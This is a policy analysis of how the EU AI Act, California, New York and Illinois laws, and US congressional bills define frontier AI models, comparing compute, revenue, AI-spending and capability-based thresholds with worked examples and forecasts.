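Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the rule applies only to other companies. If the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much compute this takes. A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has duties only for the modification.

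A third of the original compute is a high threshold for the largest models, because few other companies could afford to reach it. It is also a rather poor measure of danger, because a company could weaken a model's safeguards with far less additional training. The Commission would then have to rely on its case-by-case test.

### The systemic-risk test

The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The Commission can also add a model with equivalent capabilities or impact.

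A developer would find the comparison hard to make while planning a model, so the Act adds a presumption based on training compute. It works as follows for a company that plans to use 4 × 10^25 operations:

1. **Presumption.** The total is greater than 10^25, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Nobody has to test it first.
2. **Notification.** Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. This can be before training has finished.
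3. **Rebuttal.** The company can argue in its notification that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, and the model stays in the class if the Commission is not persuaded.

A model trained with only 8 × 10^24 operations can still be classed as having systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission if evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, using criteria that include the model's size and number of users. It can do the same if it discovers a model with systemic risk that nobody has reported to it.

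The compute threshold is therefore much less rigid than it looks. It determines who has to notify the Commission and who has to prove what, but the final classification can depend on a model's capability or impact.

However, the compute threshold may become a less accurate test of whether a model is among the most advanced. A model's training compute is fixed, while the most advanced models keep improving. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations may be among the best when it comes out and ordinary two years later, but the presumption still applies to it. As training gets cheaper, more models will pass 10^25, though only a few can match the best at any one time. The provider of an ordinary model could presumably cite the model's weaker results in a rebuttal.

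The comparison with the most advanced models depends on what other companies are doing, as the old comparison with television did. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission has broad leeway to decide whether a model matches the most advanced ones. This leeway keeps the class current but makes it harder to predict which models it will include.

The Act defines systemic risk as "specific to" high-impact capabilities, but Lenhart and colleagues observe that older and simpler systems can also discriminate against people or manipulate them. It is unclear whether those harms become systemic risks when a powerful general-purpose model causes them, and participants in drafting the code of practice, which sets out how providers can comply, argued over this.

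### Moving the threshold

When the Act was new, the Commission described 10^25 FLOP as an initial threshold meant to capture the most advanced models. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model with that much compute costs tens of millions of euros.

Under the Act, the Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can add benchmarks and other indicators in the same way. The legislators named better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change, but better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it. A recital published by artificialintelligenceact.eu gives some guidance. It says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk, but compute is becoming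 a less reliable predictor of capability.

This power is more explicit than the FCC's power to define "the public switched network", which the Sixth Circuit read narrowly. EU legislators told the Commission to change a figure and explained why it might need to, so a court would find it much harder to hold that the original figure was permanent.

The European Commission's *Article 51* shows that the Commission had not changed the figure from 10^25 by 27 July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force.

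### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left the definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" and the systemic-risk test unchanged. It mostly adjusted the rules for high-risk systems and postponed them until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

One change narrowed the definition of "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. Legislators thought the old wording might cover too much. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software that makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count, unless its failure would endanger someone. This reduces the number of systems with heavy duties without another debate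 over how to define AI.

The Omnibus also brought back a list of AI technologies, but for a different purpose. Some high-risk systems must be assessed by an independent testing body, and a new annex contains codes for the kinds of AI system each body is qualified to assess. Some codes describe the underlying technology, and the Commission can update them by delegated act. An outdated code might cause problems for a testing body, but it would not take an AI system outside the law.

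A new ban covers AI systems whose intended purpose is to generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of their use. A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban simply by describing its product as a general image generator.

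## US frontier AI statutes and bills: compute and revenue thresholds

The EU's presumption at 10^25 operations applies regardless of who trained the model. American drafters have mostly set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and added a test of the developer's size. They have reused that figure since 2023 in a vetoed California bill, three state laws and two proposals in Congress. The size test has changed much more. The first texts had none, and later ones used spending on computing, then revenue, and most recently revenue together with spending on AI.

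### The 2023 order and California's vetoed bill

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Counting both types meant that developers could not avoid the threshold by training with integer arithmetic. The order had no test based on company size or revenue, so a start-up that crossed the threshold would have had the same duty as Google. No model on the market had crossed it at the time, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

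In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety plans for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar harms. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) reports that critics objected that the bill would come to cover far more than frontier models as computing got cheaper. Legislators therefore added a requirement that the computing also cost at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

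The cost floor would have raised the effective threshold automatically. If *p* is the price of one operation, the bill applied to a model that needed more than roughly

max(10^26, $100 million ÷ *p*)

operations. At one dollar for every 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 costs exactly $100 million, and the two tests coincide. If the price halves, the same run costs $50 million, and a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. Nobody would have to amend the law. But a cost floor only corrects for cheaper computing, and cannot lower the threshold when algorithms improve.

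### SB 53 and the revenue test

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and has applied since January 2026. It kept the earlier bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, dropped the minimum training cost, and added a revenue test for developers. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The law requires any company that trains a model above the compute threshold to publish basic facts about it before release, such as its intended uses, and to report serious safety incidents. A large developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments for each new model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, and the model would contribute in one of a few listed ways,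 such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.

The law covers only "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. A model built only to design proteins would probably fall outside the law even if it took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, although the 2023 order would have covered it at a thousandth of the order's standard threshold. The revenue test counts income from any business, so a supermarket chain with enough grocery sales would be a large frontier developer if it trained one foundation model above the compute threshold.

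Some questions about SB 53's coverage remain open even though the law is in force. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing such laws, lists which companies to cover among the decisions California makes at the start.

### New York replaces its definition

New York's legislature wrote a different definition for its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. As in SB 1047, a frontier model had to exceed both the 10^26 compute threshold and a $100 million cost threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The Act also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs to have similar abilities. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that a distilled model qualified if its computing cost more than $5 million.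 The Act's duties applied to "large developers", companies that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models.

Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that it would impose broad duties on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replace the original definitions with California's, including the $500 million revenue test, and take effect on 1 January 2027.

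Removing the cost floor brought more models within the definition. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and pays $60 million for the computing. The model would have been outside the 2025 definition, but under the amended law the start-up is a frontier developer with the lighter set of duties. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will be in this position.

Removing the clause on distilled models narrowed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For example, a large company might train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then spend $8 million distilling it into a small model that takes only 10^25. The original Act covered both models. Under the amended text, a model's computing total includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model. A distilled model is normally a separate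 network with its own training run, so the larger model's computing probably does not count towards its total. If so, the company can release the small model without publishing a risk assessment for it, even if it is nearly as good as the large one at something dangerous.

The distillation clause would mainly have affected the smaller models of companies that already trained the largest ones. These companies often sell the same model family in several sizes. The clause would have had less effect on small companies that copy other developers' models. A company that spent $8 million on a distilled model and nothing else would not have been a large developer, so the Act's main duties would not have applied to it.

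Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the new revenue test as narrowing the group of companies with the additional duties. That is probably right for AI companies. A laboratory that has spent $1 billion training frontier models but earns only $30 million a year was a large developer under the 2025 text and no longer is one. But if the supermarket chain's single model cost $70 million to train, the chain would have been outside the original Act and would now have the full set of duties.

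### Illinois copies the definition

Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. Its definitions match New York's almost word for word. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027, and must publish a risk plan and hire an independent auditor from January 2028.

*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls the thresholds "materially identical" in all three states. A company covered by one law will therefore almost certainly be covered by the others if it operates in those states. This avoids some of the confusion that different state definitions would cause, but any flaw in California's wording is now in all three statutes.

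One flaw in the enacted Illinois definitions is that they don't expressly address companies that modify somebody else's model. Under an earlier amendment by the Illinois General Assembly, the original developer would not have been responsible for a version made by an unaffiliated company, and the second company would have counted as a frontier developer only if it met the definition for its own version. If a company adds 10^22 operations to an open model that took 2 × 10^26, the modified model's total seems to exceed the threshold, but the company did almost none of that computing. New York's text suggests that the company would not be a frontier developer, because a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. The Illinois wording is less clear. The European Commission's guidelines give a number for such cases, a third of the original training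 compute.

### Two proposals in Congress and one from Anthropic

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They wanted to collect comments before formally introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). The draft uses the 10^26 compute threshold, but a company counts as a frontier developer only if it also had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. The full duties begin at $500 million in revenue, as in the states. The draft would therefore exempt a new company with no revenue from even the lighter duties, however powerful its model.

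On 23 July they and four other members introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It removes the revenue minimum for frontier developers, so any company with a model above 10^26 has some duties. It then bases the higher tiers on both revenue and spending, counted over the previous 36 months:

- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending. It must publish a risk plan and have an annual audit.
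- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. A licensed outside organisation must also assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

The large tier's revenue threshold is low, averaging less than $17 million a year, so AI spending will usually decide whether a company belongs there. One co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, argued that tying coverage to substantial investment in AI research would leave smaller innovators free to build products (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). AI spending fits the bill's purpose better than total revenue. The supermarket chain would have only the lightest duties unless it invested $1 billion in AI.

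The FRONTIER Act could also replace the states' thresholds with its own. One clause would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this clause. Under this clause, an AI company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $700 million on AI over three years would drop from the full state duties to the lightest federal ones.

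The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by September. It was still before Congress in October, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. The reported thresholds in Anthropic's draft are based on harm. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court.

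Such a test limits when the government can act, but doesn't determine which companies have to prepare plans and reports. The draft was a company's proposal, not a bill before Congress. Safety advocates mostly criticized how hard it would be to block a model and the lack of licensing for outside evaluators. Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's wording on preemption of state law, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

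### Who can change the thresholds

The table shows the tests side by side. The company test in the state laws applies only to the full set of duties.

| Text and status | Model test | Company test | Who can change the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023), revoked | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | None | Commerce Secretary |
| SB 1047, California, vetoed 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and at least $100 million in computing | None | A state agency, for the compute line from 2027 |
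| SB 53, California, in force | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million annual revenue | Legislature, after yearly reviews |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 text, replaced | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million in total computing costs for frontier models | Legislature |
| RAISE Act, amended, from January 2027 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million annual revenue | Legislature, after yearly reports |
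| SB 315, Illinois, in stages from 2027 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million annual revenue | Legislature, after yearly reports |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million annual revenue for any duties, $500 million for all | Congress, after yearly recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act, in committee | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue and AI spending over three years, for the higher tiers | Commerce under secretary, upwards only |

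The state laws give agencies less power over the definition than the 2023 order or SB 1047 did. In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements, but the Act does not expressly let it change the 10^26 or $500 million figures. The office can use its annual reports, which start in 2028, to recommend changes. The first Illinois report is due in 2029.

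LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warned that California's legislators would probably leave updating mechanisms out of their AI laws unless somebody championed them, even though a threshold could become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and aim to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. This power, like the European Commission's power over the EU threshold, is explicit and has a stated purpose, so a court would find it hard to read narrowly.

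However, the under secretary would have to consider improvements in algorithms but could not lower the compute threshold in response. If a dangerous model needed only 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the under secretary could not bring it under the Act. One argument for this restriction is that elected legislators would decide whether to impose duties on new companies. But Congress has left communications definitions unchanged for decades, and AI developers could find training methods that need less compute long before Congress lowered the threshold.

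### The dispute over a line at 10^25

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover start-ups. The state laws and both House texts use 10^26, so his objection applies more directly to a threshold like the EU's. The objection is plausible for a threshold based on compute alone. The European Commission estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros, which a start-up with large investors can afford, and the cost is likely to fall.

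During a dispute with David Sacks and others in August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies below a certain level of revenue or spending (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)). He was answering the charge that the company's proposals would burden small competitors. With such an exemption, a lower compute threshold would cover more models from large companies without giving start-ups the same duties.

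The exemption answers Sacks better if it is complete. Under the state laws, a start-up above the compute threshold still has to publish basic information and report serious incidents. These duties are small compared with the cost of training the model. But lawmakers or regulators can add duties for companies already covered by the definition without changing it, as the Canadian regulator could with exempt streaming services. New York's office already has some power to do this. The Great American AI Act draft would give start-ups more certainty because it would exempt companies with $50 million in revenue or less from all its frontier rules, whether the compute threshold was 10^25 or 10^26.

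### The case for regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked at the White House and now works at OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, would rely much less on the compute threshold. They propose an entity-based definition, which covers a company because of its size or activity. Their sample wording would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

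They also argue that training compute is becoming harder to count. It is unclear whether a model's total should include the compute another model used to generate its training data, or the compute used in a training run that failed and had to be restarted. If a model keeps learning after release, the count might never end. These questions can be answered, but states with the same definition could answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to choose the count that kept them below the threshold.

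Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to making a dangerous capability the trigger for regulation, because developers would then have a reason to avoid looking for such capabilities in their own models. One purpose of regulating frontier AI at this stage is to find out what the models can do, so the law should apply before anyone knows.

The strongest argument for regulating developers rather than individual models is that some risks belong to the company as a whole. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a model, or a developer might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. Duties that attach to a single large model could miss all of these risks. A failure in a bank's procedures can likewise make a safe financial product suddenly dangerous, so many banking rules depend on the size of the institution. Drug law can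 regulate each product separately because a medicine already on sale rarely becomes riskier because of what its maker does later.

A company-wide duty also makes it less important to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The developer could report regularly on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was running. The state laws have moved partly in this direction, since the risk plans they require must cover company-wide matters such as internal governance and security. But those duties still apply only once a developer has a model above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this kind of hybrid as a possible intermediate step.

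The spending-based definition still requires a definition of AI, because somebody has to decide which spending counts. Its sample wording refers to "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" with abilities like those of human thought, which is technology-specific and harder for a company to apply than a revenue figure. The FRONTIER Act counts almost any spending on AI development, including security and evaluation. A draft statute by Ball counts only spending that is mostly attributable to frontier research, which is closer to the aim but leaves more room for accounting disputes. Australia's Convergence Review also needed a functional element alongside size thresholds to define its proposed "content service enterprises".

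Companies might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. Even so, the statute needs to define affiliates carefully. New York's definition includes companies that control each other directly or indirectly. The FRONTIER Act mentions only control "through an intermediary", so someone could argue that it excludes a subsidiary owned directly by its parent. A court might well reject that argument, but Congress could prevent it with a one-word change.

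### Small companies with dangerous models, large ones with harmless models

Four imaginary companies show how differently the definitions can work:

- **The biology firm** has $5 million in revenue. It starts with an open model that took 5 × 10^25 operations and adds a little training on dangerous viruses.
- **The laboratory** has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. It spent $1.5 billion on AI research last year and has no revenue.
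- **The supermarket chain** has $20 billion in annual revenue and one mediocre general-purpose model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It has spent $300 million on AI in three years.
- **The technology company** earns $10 billion a year and spends $2 billion of it on general-purpose AI research. Its models are harmless, and none exceeds 5 × 10^25 operations.

| | State laws | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample |
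|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology firm | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Laboratory | Lighter duties | Outside | Lightest tier | Covered |
| Supermarket chain | Full duties | Full duties | Lightest tier | Outside |
| Technology company | Outside | Outside | Outside | Covered |

None of the definitions covers the biology firm, whose model may be the most dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would be inadequate if such capabilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own. This is a reasonable defence of entity-based regulation as one part of the law, but a poor reason to give up model-based rules, since a test of what models can do might at least identify the biology firm's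 model.

The laboratory is a more serious problem for the laws and bills, because it does the kind of work they are meant to regulate. A laboratory can train a very capable model before it has any customers, and therefore before it has revenue from them. It would meet the FRONTIER Act's spending test, but the bill also requires $50 million in revenue for the large tier. Removing that condition would barely affect ordinary start-ups, which do not spend $1 billion on AI in three years.

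The sample definition is over-inclusive for the technology company if the company's models are harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan could answer that the government can learn whether they are harmless only by requiring some disclosure, and that a company with a $2 billion research budget can afford to write reports. The burden on the regulator may matter more, since its few technical experts would spend time on models that did not need it. The supermarket chain has a stronger version of the same complaint about the state laws because it does far less AI research.

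Company size is a sensible test for duties that need staff and money, such as audits and detailed risk plans, but it is much less suitable for deciding when a government may stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend any frontier developer's model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the company's revenue. This power would apply to the laboratory but not to the biology firm, whose model used too little computing power to meet the bill's threshold.

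## Training compute or measured capability as the legal test

The biology firm's model falls below every threshold set at 10^26 operations because lawmakers count the computing used to train a model instead of testing what the model can do. Training compute is practical to count, but it has become a less reliable guide to capability. Several organisations have proposed measuring capability itself, which would cover some models that a compute threshold misses but is much harder to do consistently.

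### Why legislators count operations

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), describes four things a threshold can measure: the developer's size, the cost of building the model (which includes training compute), the model's results on tests, and its impact, such as how many people use it.

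Bommasani and colleagues would start from the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups can use revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability can test for that ability. But they also ask when a quantity can first be measured, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it, and compute does well on all three.

A compute threshold lets a developer know before training starts whether the law will cover its model, and some duties depend on knowing this early. For example, a company can hardly take required precautions with its training data if it learns only after release that the law applies.

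The operators of data centres may also be able to verify the count. The basic calculation is

training compute ≈ chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of capacity used.

If 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second run for 90 days at 40% of capacity, they perform about 6 × 10^25 operations. A regulator could compare that total with the rule-of-thumb estimate for language models, 6 × parameters × tokens, and ask about any large gap. Citing earlier AI policy in New York, Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it covers them.

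Training compute is much harder to estimate without access to the developer's records. Epoch AI, a research group, tried to list every publicly disclosed model trained with at least 10^25 operations. Its mid-2025 list had 33 models, but it rated only nine of the compute estimates as high-precision, and it could not rule out that another 22 models met the threshold. A regulator can therefore check a model's operation count easily only if the law gives it access to the records.

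### How many models cross the thresholds

The first model known to have passed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The same report projects how many notable models will have passed it in later years:

| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment stalls | About 10 | 61 |
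| Past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms | About 80 | 528 |

GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

These totals overstate the burden because they count models rather than companies, and one developer may train many models. They also include models that will be obsolete by then. But the totals are too low in another respect, because Epoch AI counts a base model and the versions built on it as one model. It counts the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 once, for example, whereas a law might count both.

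A fixed threshold becomes over-inclusive if its purpose is to select the few most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest amount of compute used to train a model in any given year is only a twenty-fifth of the maximum two years later.

Legislators could raise the compute threshold periodically or define it as a share of the largest training run. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, only about 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run. With a relative threshold, however, a developer would have to know how much compute its rivals had used, which they often keep secret. Kobosko's 2% threshold for internet traffic has the same weakness.

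### Where compute stops tracking capability

Under-inclusion is harder to fix because it depends on how much capability developers get from each operation. Epoch AI has useful evidence on this from work done for another purpose. When a developer does not disclose enough to calculate a language model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. This method works only if scores and compute rise together. In a check on a handful of models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

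That is a fairly close relationship, given that the models in the check differed in compute by a factor of more than fifty. But Epoch AI had to limit the comparison to models that used compute at least as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family, because efficiency improves over time. It also excluded "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation when they answer. Compute is therefore a reasonable proxy among ordinary language models of a similar age, but a worse one across generations or between different kinds of model.

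Better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If that amount halved every year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 6 × 10^24 after four years, below even the EU's threshold. More computing also does not guarantee a better model. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it did not perform markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods.

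Developers can also get a capable model cheaply by starting from an existing one. The Center for Data Innovation lists several techniques besides distillation, including quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, and pruning, which removes parts of the network. A quantized or pruned copy arguably keeps the original's count of training operations, because the original training run produced its numbers, but a distilled model probably does not. Bommasani and colleagues list distillation and training on large amounts of artificial data among the practices that complicate counting compute.

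A third reason is the computation a model does while answering, when it can write out a long chain of reasoning or produce many answers and pick the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the thresholds in the EU AI Act and the revoked US executive order with British plans, and finds that none of them counts this computation. In his illustrative example, an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. A lower threshold would not fully solve the problem, since customers may decide how much computation to buy after the developer has finished training.

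Training compute also means different things for different products. Epoch AI found no image generator above 10^25 operations, even among those near the top of the rankings in mid-2025. Training compute doesn't measure distribution either, so a model that few people use can have the same total as one that runs in thousands of hospitals.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms. More than 60 people and organisations commented on a draft of the California report. Those who discussed compute disagreed about whether thresholds were useful, but all acknowledged significant flaws. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute should not be the only test. If legislators use it at all, it may work best as an "initial filter" that picks out, with little effort, companies or models for closer examination. Ansari similarly calls thresholds a useful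 pre-screen.

A filter can select too many models, because someone reviews each one and can release those that are harmless. Nobody reviews the models it misses, so those mistakes go uncorrected. The defence therefore supports a fairly low threshold with light duties and a second test. The EU's rules come close to this, since a developer can contest the presumption at 10^25 operations and the Commission can add models below it. The defence gives much less support to the American state laws, which set the threshold ten times higher and have no second test for models below it.

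Bommasani and colleagues were even more sceptical of ordinary measures of company size. They noted that DeepSeek was small but influential, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could look small if a law counted staff. Such a test could also cover companies like supermarket chains. California's legislators later adopted a general revenue test anyway, but only for the fuller set of duties.

### Definitions based on capability

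Most jurisdictions outside the United States use neither a compute threshold nor a capability test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys places that host no frontier developer, such as Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the EU. Seventeen of the twenty define general-purpose AI or a type of it. Fifteen of those rely only on a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold and a power to designate models.

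The survey labels numerical thresholds "capability-based" even when they measure compute or the number of parameters. This blurs an important difference, because compute and parameter count describe how a developer built the model, not how well it performs. The survey found that only five of 20 binding instruments define general-purpose AI or a similar concept. Definitions are more common in guidance and strategy papers, where a mistake has less serious consequences.

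The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, has a definition that does depend on performance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, quote it and propose a similar one of their own:

- **The Forum's definition** covers a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.
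- **The one-year-behind test** covers a general-purpose model or system if its results on a wide range of general benchmarks trail the best in the world by a year at most.

Suppose the best model of a year ago scored 148 on some index. Under either definition, a new model that scores 152 is a frontier model, however little computing its developer used. Brundage and colleagues say the main difference is that their definition also covers systems, so it can include the software around a model. The definitions also use different comparison groups. A powerful model that a company keeps for internal use does not raise the Forum's standard, because it is not widely deployed, but it could count as the state of the art under Brundage and colleagues' definition.

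Brundage and colleagues wrote their definition to decide which companies need outside audits, and they don't present it as finished statutory language. They concede that proxies such as compute and revenue are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and to update it regularly in consultation with industry. The agency could then change what is measured as well as the threshold. But companies could not know what the law covered until the agency had chosen its tests, and the agency would need enough staff to keep them current. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that the agency had substantially fewer resources than its British counterpart, which had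 more than 100 technical staff.

### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He wanted AI companies to use it in shared safety standards, not in a statute. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on AI, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

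Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. At each point in a test text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If the text has *N* tokens, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log(probability the model gave to each actual next token)

and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower numbers are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

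*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that its models began solving open mathematical problems once loss reached about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.1, which means the models' uncertainty went from that of an even choice among 2.7 tokens to that of an even choice among 2.1.

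Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it falls when a better training method produces a better predictor with the same number of operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an X user called Tenobrus, who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of his figures, which compare loss with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

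| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

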